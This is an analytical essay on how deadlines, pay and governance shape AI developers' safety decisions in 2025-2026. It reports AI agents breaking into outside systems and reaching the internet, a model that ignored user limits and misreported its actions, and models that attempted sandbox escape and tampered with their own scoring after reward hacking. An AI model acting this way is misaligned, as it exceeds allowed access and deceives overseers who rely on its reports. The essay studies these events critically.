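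The Llama 4 entry is weaker evidence about safety than the GPT-4o update. An inflated score mainly harms developers who choose the wrong model because of it, and entering a special version does not imply that anyone skipped a safety test. But votes, like thumbs-up ratings, favor answers that please people. A team that tunes a model to win votes could make it more sycophantic without noticing, for the same reason that OpenAI's A/B test missed the problem.

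### How long testers had

Shorter safety testing can be a sign of haste, but it can also result from automation. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 said that OpenAI had shortened safety testing for GPT-4o and some later models. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, and that automation had made its later tests faster. Both the reports and the reply could be accurate. If software can run in a day what once took staff two weeks, a shorter test may be just as thorough for known dangers. But it also leaves people less time to notice problems that the software does not check for, as OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update.

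The public record for 2026 gives the dates of decisions but not how long tests lasted. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a coming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards during development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at that level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The 25 days between the two announcements included new evaluations and stronger protections, but neither gives the number of days testers spent with the final version.

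Even a longer test could miss a problem if it didn't cover the situations where the problem arose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI then built a simulation to see whether its models would behave that way again. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, a later model, never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as people intend.

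The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in different simulations before its public release and found the opposite pattern. Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI's simulation also left the safeguards inactive, so their absence does not obviously explain the difference. A model may well learn to behave safely in one kind of test and still misbehave in another. If a developer rewarded staff for a good result on a test modelled on its last accident, they would have little reason to look for other ways the model could fail.

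### OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI also slowed its training that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company stopped RL training of its latest models intended for release while it improved security and monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

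The order of events suggests that the incident did more than the Astra results to start the slowdown. *Path to Astra* says that the two-week pause followed the incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days before the Astra announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The Astra results then triggered a requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to slow Astra's development until the company had suitable safeguards.

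OpenAI says the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many workloads were still waiting in mid-August to move to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so people working on capability probably waited longer. The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If this comes out of a research team's own allocation of chips, the team can run fewer experiments and has a reason to resent the monitoring. If the company provides extra chips, the team loses much less. OpenAI has not said which it does.

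A second pause followed in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

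The September incident also shows how staff could meet a safety target without achieving its purpose. In August OpenAI had set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity. In September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A manager who judged the monitoring team only on the speed of its alerts would have considered the response a success. Mint does not report how serious the system rated the alert, so it is unclear whether the delay broke the rule on pausing.

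### The October launch that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026 as planned. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, which its predecessors sometimes abandoned too early. But it was worse at staying within the limits that users set, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, including by failing to report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

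These results resemble the multitask problem, except that the two goals conflict within the model as well as in how staff divide their time. Training a model to persist can also train it to push past a limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. A team judged only on how many tasks the model completes would have counted GPT-6.1 as progress. OpenAI could see the problem because it also measured the unwanted behaviour.

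The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let deception block a launch, but this does not prove that the promise caused the decision. By late September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed several security incidents, and Altman had joined other executives in calling for slower AI development. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI therefore had a political reason to look careful. It also had a commercial reason to keep the model on schedule, because it was about to hold its developer conference, where it has unveiled products in the past.

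NPR attributes the security concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained the decision in public, but neither fact establishes who made it. Jain may have been able to stop the launch alone, or she may have advised a chief executive who had already decided to be cautious. The difference is important to staff because a researcher who raises a problem under a sympathetic chief executive may have no protection under the next one.

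OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 and days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 because it did not stay within its limits, and Bloomberg gives no figures for how well GPT-6.2 does so.

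The new model sold poorly. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, implying a forecast of around $62 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, attributes these figures to unnamed sources, who mostly blame GPT-6.2's weak debut. They do not blame the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1, and nobody can tell whether that model would have sold better. But staff who own OpenAI shares may still link the missed revenue target to the decision to hold back a model. That could make the next delay harder to argue for, even if the first one did not reduce revenue.

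### Anthropic's flawed training tasks

At Anthropic, the conflict between speed and safety arose during training, months before any launch. Reinforcement learning uses environments, which are tasks where the model's attempts are scored automatically. If an environment has a loophole, the model can earn a high score by cheating, and training then makes cheating more likely, so someone has to check each environment before the model trains on it.

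By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated systems flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each flag, and problems grew faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments during the freeze and returned them to use only after repairing them.

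This looks like another case where measurable work moved faster than careful work, because environments are easy to count and hidden loopholes are hard to see. Anthropic does not say that it rewarded anyone for producing more environments. It says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Pressure from a long queue and a waiting research team could explain this, but so could having seen many actual false alarms that week.

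To test the effect of skipping the checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Neglecting the checks can therefore have serious consequences. The experiment does not measure how much harm a few missed loopholes would do, because a normal training run mixes flawed environments with many more sound ones.

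The problem continued after the April freeze. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations that an outside partner had set up wrongly. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment this severe. After the incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it installed real-time monitoring. Some environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

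Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports this alongside the summer pause, but Anthropic says it was part of an effort that began in April, before the incidents.

Each team had to meet strict security criteria before it could return to its normal work. This is the clearest known case of a developer changing what its staff had to do to get something they wanted, since engineers who missed building features could return to them only by finishing the security work. Like any threshold, such a rule gives a team in a hurry a reason to do just enough to pass. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria.

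### Meta's delay, as its chief executive tells it

The public knows least about Meta's delay. On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company had held back Muse for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse as an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg did not say when Muse was originally due for release, what problem Meta found or who proposed waiting.

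Zuckerberg also had a reason to attribute the delay to safety. Amodei had called days earlier for the whole industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg cited the delay as proof that each company can set a safe pace for itself. He argued that customers will reject AI agents that do not do what they ask, and that companies face legal liability if their models cause harm. His account of the delay may be accurate, but products also run late because they do not work well enough, and a company can honestly cite safety when a delay had several causes.

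The GPT-4o update counts against his point about customers, because the users in OpenAI's test liked a model that was bad for some of them. Customers are good at noticing when an agent books the wrong flight, but worse at noticing when it flatters them.

### What made the dates give way

| Decision in 2026 | What staff had found | Had a public incident come first? | Did a written rule reportedly require it? |
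|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's April freeze | Flawed training environments | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Weak security in research systems | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI's slowdown on Astra | High scores on cyberattack tests | Yes, with other models | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments | Gaps in monitoring | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI's September training pause | A model with internet access | Yes, in July | None reported |
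| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 | Deception and disregard for limits | Yes, with other models | An internal safety standard |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Not disclosed | Unknown, as Meta gave no dates | Not disclosed |

Incidents preceded most of these decisions. The April freeze is the best evidence that a developer can slow down on staff findings alone. Anthropic made a smaller decision of the same kind in February, when it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. Both decisions concerned training, where a delay is less visible to customers than a missed launch. They may also have been good for business, since a model that cheats on its training tasks learns less about doing them properly.

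The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is the strongest example of a developer calling off a planned launch because of a test result, since OpenAI has described the model's faults and had set a launch date. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same result would have stopped the launch a year earlier, before the incidents and the political attention. In April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a release despite a warning, but that warning was based on a few testers' impressions, which are easier to overrule than a failed test.

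Written rules do not explain the pattern well. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down on Astra, but Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause that February. Axios reports that Anthropic argued then that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while careless rivals continued. Anthropic still paused part of its training that summer, perhaps because OpenAI was slowing down too. When two close rivals lose a few weeks at about the same time, neither falls far behind the other, and staff whose rewards depend on rank lose less than if their company had stopped alone.

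### Why these cases cannot give a rate

We cannot tell from these cases how often AI developers neglect safety to meet a target, because outsiders learned of them only when something went wrong or a company chose to speak. Suppose developers made 200 launches and rushed the safety work on 20 of them, and 10% of the rushed launches led to a public failure. Now suppose they rushed 100 of the 200, and 2% of those failed publicly. Outsiders would know of two cases in either scenario, although the rate of neglect is 10% in the first and 50% in the second.

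The GPT-4o updates come closest to a complete series. OpenAI had released five major ones in ChatGPT in about a year. If one of the five was seriously faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of serious faults runs from 0.5% to 72%. Even this range overstates the precision of the estimate, since the series attracts attention only because it contains a failure. The rate would also count all serious faults, whether or not they resulted from neglect.

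Delays have the same problem. A company that moves a launch date it never announced leaves no public record, so careful decisions may be much more common than they seem. Companies also have a reason to publicise caution when politicians are watching, and to attribute an ordinary delay to safety. A count of known delays would therefore partly measure how much companies wanted to talk about them. To estimate how often a developer delays launches for safety, a researcher would need its list of every planned launch, with the original date, the test results and any objections staff raised before the decision.

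## What staff at AI developers say

Release records seldom cover the objections staff raised or how raising them affected their careers. Some staff have described both in interviews, resignation statements and open letters, but those who speak are not a random sample of the people who build the models.

### Ethics workers and the launch calendar

Two interview studies, both now dated, asked technology workers about these pressures systematically. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The interviewees worked in engineering, law, product management and other fields, and all did some work on responsible AI, which mostly meant making products fair and accountable. The researchers found them through contacts and asked them to recommend others.

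Eleven of the 26 interviewees did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. One said that many of these volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and reviews did not cover their responsible AI work, which is an example of the multitask problem. A few said their employers recognised the work and paid them for it.

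*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The smallest employer had about 6,000 staff, so the sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller then.

The ethics workers rarely faced hostility. One of them, Sam, said product teams liked her suggestions but told her they had no time because they had to launch. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time for anything else. Teams welcomed suggestions when a product was still an idea, but they often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when the same suggestion could delay the launch.

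Measurement also caused trouble at a company that depended on user engagement. An intern there had to find proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but nobody had to prove that the feature was safe. He never saw proof of such a loss, so the company kept pursuing engagement.

Ali and colleagues conclude that staff had promotions at stake when they chose between a deadline and an ethical concern. They infer this from how companies set goals and from what ethics workers said about colleagues, not from promotion records. Only four interviews were with people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role. One, a director, said that his company reviewed its launches and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

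Safety teams at AI developers today do different work, such as testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and may have more power over launches. The interviews are better evidence of past pressure at large technology companies than of current pressure at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What people said on their way out

Resignation statements are more recent and come from people who worked at the developers. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had helped lead a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Staff rarely speak publicly about how a developer divides its computing power, and the broken promise makes this stronger evidence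 than a research team's usual wish for more. Leike did not claim that computing power went to the teams with the best benchmark scores.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would lead the company to maximise engagement, as she thought Facebook had, and make users more dependent on AI. Scripps News quotes her as writing that this "may already be underway", so she was partly making a prediction. The GPT-4o update had already shown how a model that pleases users can be bad for them.

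Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. He wrote that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values guided its actions, but he did not mention a target, deadline or reward in the reported parts of his letter. He also wanted to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), so his reasons for leaving were mixed.

Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives a long Turkish translation of his post, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but wanted to reach self-improving AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

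This belief can reverse the effect of conscience on a launch decision. The engineer in the earlier example expects a launch to cause $1 million in harm on average. If she also thinks a three-week delay would let a careless rival take the lead and cause $3 million in harm, then the more she cares about strangers, the more she will want to launch, even without a bonus.

She may be right about the rival, but the belief is convenient for someone whose shares gain value when the company moves faster. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

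In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His complaint was about what the company was trying to build, so the complaint would apply even if every team had completed every safety test.

### A letter asking for a shared slowdown

In July 2026, employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

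By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy. The total soon passed 1,200. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports that signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI business also signed.

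*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that the two companies at the centre of the race, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the idea. OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing AI development, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

According to the letter, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why staff might want a collective slowdown without wanting their own employer to slow down. Companies in Han and colleagues' race face the same pressure. Someone who works for such a company can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone and still work at full speed until it exists.

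A signature is therefore poor evidence of what someone does in the week before a launch. An engineer could sign whether or not she would delay her own model. Anthropic's staff had little to fear from signing, since their chief executive had signed too. Signatories also disagreed about the proposal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis.

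We also cannot tell whether most staff agree. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 9,000 employees, so even if all 1,200 signatories worked at those two companies, they would be only about 13% of the staff. Many of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter.

### Mission and money

Some staff appear to care about more than money. In August 2025 Amodei said many of his employees were turning down offers from Meta, even though Anthropic would not match them. Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that the offers went as high as $100 million. But staff who expected Anthropic to grow also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, and its market value reached $1.35 trillion after its IPO in November.

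Amodei also says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. According to Fore's *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (2026), he asks them to give that reason to the companies they rejected, and claims that a rival that hears the same reason five times tends to copy the practice. He has an interest in telling this story, but Coxon's history supports part of it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

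The podcast host Wiblin similarly argues that companies respond to objections from staff because they fear losing people they need. If he and Amodei are right, competition for staff pushes companies towards caution as well as speed. This competition probably strengthens public commitments more than routine testing, because applicants can read a commitment but cannot see whether a team skipped a test.

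Amodei has become less sure about newer employees and has questioned whether they are joining for the right reasons, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). The article also describes an interview in which Anthropic asked an applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

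The question is a weak test of motives because candidates can guess which answer the company wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One candidate admitted that they would be unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The question may therefore select both people who have little interest in money and people who are good at hiding theirs.

### Arguing about safety at OpenAI

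OpenAI says its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said this in October 2026 to defend its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and mentioned a further breach of trust that it did not describe, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

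The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

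Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation, which could fit either one. Whichever is right, employees who do not know exactly what three colleagues were fired for may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang fears that people will stop speaking up, though OpenAI says it still encourages them to.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

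People who leave in protest often disagreed with their colleagues long before leaving. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, apparently did not sign the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return, although 95% of staff did.

An invented example shows how far public testimony could mislead. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have seen a team cut safety work to meet a date. If 10% of them resign and speak out, and 1% of the other employees do so for different reasons, then 10 of the 19 people who speak will describe cut safety work. That is 53% of those who speak, though only 10% of all employees saw it happen. If a researcher surveyed current staff instead, and half of those who saw the problem refused to take part, the survey would find a rate of about 5%.

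Shares give current staff a reason to refuse. According to Fore, the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the IPO price. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he left after four months and employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too.

Owning stock does not stop every employee from speaking publicly about AI's dangers. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. But Amodei often warns about the dangers of AI himself. A current employee would find it much harder to admit that their own team had skipped a test to earn a bonus.

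Confidentiality terms also limit what people can reveal. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn", in 2024. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies responsible, and asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.

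Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter, which criticised their own employers, stayed anonymous. The 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked a government to act and had senior executives' support, but 267 of its signatories, about a quarter, still stayed anonymous.

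## Boards, release authority and outside assessors

An employee's objection can delay a launch only if it reaches someone with the power to delay it. On paper, AI developers give that power to boards, safety committees and risk officers, among others. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors.

### One disputed launch

In the earlier example, a team of forty has a model that is due to launch on 1 June but sometimes helps users break into computer networks. The tester who found the flaw in mid-May wants three weeks to fix it, and the product manager wants to launch.

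The company's leaders have already influenced this dispute through the goals they set. If the board approved a plan that promised customers the model on 1 June, the product manager will see a three-week delay as her own failure. The delay would reflect much less badly on her if the plan had promised the model once it passed a security test. A board can choose between these plans in January without knowing anything about the flaw.

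A tester who finds a flaw has to persuade whoever holds release authority, the power to approve, delay or stop a launch. A product manager weighs the flaw against her deadline. A safety officer with no stake in the date may be easier to persuade, but the officer's refusal has little effect if the chief executive can overrule it without giving a reason.

Requiring a second approval also blocks more sound launches. Suppose each of two approvers, judging alone, would allow 40% of dangerous launches and block 10% of sound ones. If both have to agree, only 16% of dangerous launches go ahead, but the company also blocks 19% of sound ones. These figures assume that the two judge independently. Two people who report to the same boss and have to meet the same release date may well think alike, and if the second always follows the first, 40% of dangerous launches still go ahead.

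A tester's warning may never reach the people who approve a release. If it must go through three managers, each with a 70% chance of passing it on, it has about a 34% chance of arriving. A direct line from testers to a board committee would avoid this problem, though the committee would have to deal with many false alarms.

Reporting the flaw could also hurt the tester's career. In July the product manager will write his performance review, and she can mark him down for poor teamwork without mentioning the flaw. If he sees a 30% chance of losing $100,000 in stock this way, his expected loss from speaking up is $30,000, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. A rule against firing people who raise concerns would not help him, because nobody has fired him. He needs someone other than the product manager to check the review.

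### Who can say no

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for managing severe risks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment, and the launch plan based on it, are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also studies whether the model could help cyberattackers.

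Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, need to approve a launch only in special cases, such as when the company argues that its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose. Staff in a race are likely to find that argument attractive, because a rival has usually just launched something similar. Requiring approval from people outside management therefore adds a check where competition is most likely to distort judgement.

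It is less clear when this check applies. Sharma writes that approval is necessary when the decision relies "heavily" on the comparison with rivals, while GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes approval as necessary when the decision is "partly" based on that comparison. Suppose the product manager argues that the model's safeguards will stop most attacks, and adds that a rival's model already offers the same help. The board and trust would have to vote under GovAI's description, but might not under Sharma's. Managers who wanted to avoid a vote could also leave out the comparison and rely only on the safeguards.

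In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Without these powers, trustees would depend on management to report its own mistakes.

OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, recommends removing that power. One argument for keeping it is that a panel that expects blame for accidents but no credit for launches may be too cautious. Sharma suggests a compromise in which a record made before the release must name anyone who overrides a pause and give their reasons. The chief executive could still launch, but could not later claim that no particular person was responsible for the decision.

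OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the company's executives, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a 1% fall in the company's value then would have cost it $1.3 billion. The Foundation's mission is to benefit humanity, and it plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society against AI's dangers. Both the mission and the spending plan could make its directors reluctant to hold back a profitable model.

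Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary for-profit company. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which of DeepMind's internal bodies, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. The Institute recommends that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

| Developer | Who normally decides | Who else has power over the decision | Has that other body publicly stopped a launch? |
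|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, in special cases | None reported |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | None reported |
| Google DeepMind | Executives | Unclear | None reported |

To show that a committee changed a decision, outsiders would need evidence that managers planned to launch, that the committee objected, and that the launch was then delayed or cancelled. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 meets only part of this standard, because the company has not disclosed who made the decision. A committee that has never used its veto may be powerless, or managers may take it so seriously that they never propose a launch it would refuse. Outsiders would need the committee's private records to tell which is true.

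A company must also be able to afford to delay a launch. Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, a board should have its finance chief estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers, computing bills and staff pay. In the disputed launch, the finance chief might find that a three-week delay would cancel everyone's bonus. The board could then change the bonus terms in advance, instead of asking forty people to give up their bonuses in the last week of May.

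### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's trust is meant to be free of the pressures that affect staff. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but earns it no money. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, according to Financial Express, and the chair receives another $25,000. The trust's rules forbid trustees to own Anthropic shares and forbid linking their pay to the company's profits. A trustee who supports delaying a release therefore loses no money if the share price falls.

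The directors whom the trustees elect do have a financial stake. From 2027, each non-employee director will receive $325,000 in stock and $100,000 in cash a year. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, a director would lose $32,500 on one year's award. That is a small sum for people who run large companies, but directors who keep several years of awards would lose more.

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders receives a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to vote that share, according to Financial Express. Other employees receive stock with voting rights only on limited matters.

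According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. One argument for this power is that a trust nobody can overrule might make a disastrous mistake. But unlike the trustees, founders and employees own shares, so they would stand to lose money if the trust insisted on an expensive delay.

The trust is also too slow to settle a dispute like the tester's. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to work through the directors it elects. To stop the 1 June launch, the trustees would have to learn of the flaw, persuade or replace the directors, and have the board overrule management, all in about two weeks. In practice they can do more by choosing cautious directors long before a dispute begins.

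The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they are likely to notice. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and its newest member, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. If he is right, it might catch a chief executive who hides information from the board but miss a weak test of whether a model can attack networks.

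The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the legal agreement behind the trust could leave it weak in practice, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic has since filed the agreement publicly, so outsiders can check some of this concern. Sharma found that outside investors can sue to enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. At Anthropic's November valuation, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, so in most disputes the public would depend on one of them to act.

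Two Anthropic directors watch safety more closely as members of the board's safety and risk committee. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Neither is an AI researcher, so they probably rely on staff to explain technical risks. Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, Anthropic says. He has therefore spent years in an industry where a regulator can reject a product after the company has spent heavily on it.

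Narasimhan also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, so he is well placed to ask whether rewards for growth conflict with safety. But the committee's known task covers only executives, and no developer's published documents give a board committee the job of checking how a missed launch date affects ordinary staff's ratings or promotions. In the disputed launch, the tester's July review would normally stay between him and his managers.

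### When OpenAI's staff helped to reverse its board

OpenAI's board had broad formal powers in November 2023 and used them to dismiss Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that OpenAI's directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, under a structure that Altman had helped to design. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, and OpenAI began to build a new board.

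Time attributes the reversal of Altman's dismissal to pressure from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, from venture capitalists, and from staff who held valuable shares. The 95% of staff who signed the letter demanding his return had a financial motive, because the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. An engineer with $2 million in shares, for example, gave up nothing by signing the letter but could lose most of that money if the company collapsed.

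Shares alone probably do not explain so many signatures. Suppose a quarter of the staff had joined recently and owned few or no shares. Even if everyone who refused to sign belonged to this group, 80% of the group would still have signed. They may have expected to receive shares later, but they may also have admired Altman, feared for their jobs, thought the board had explained itself badly, or followed their colleagues. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made the threat to leave believable whatever their reasons.

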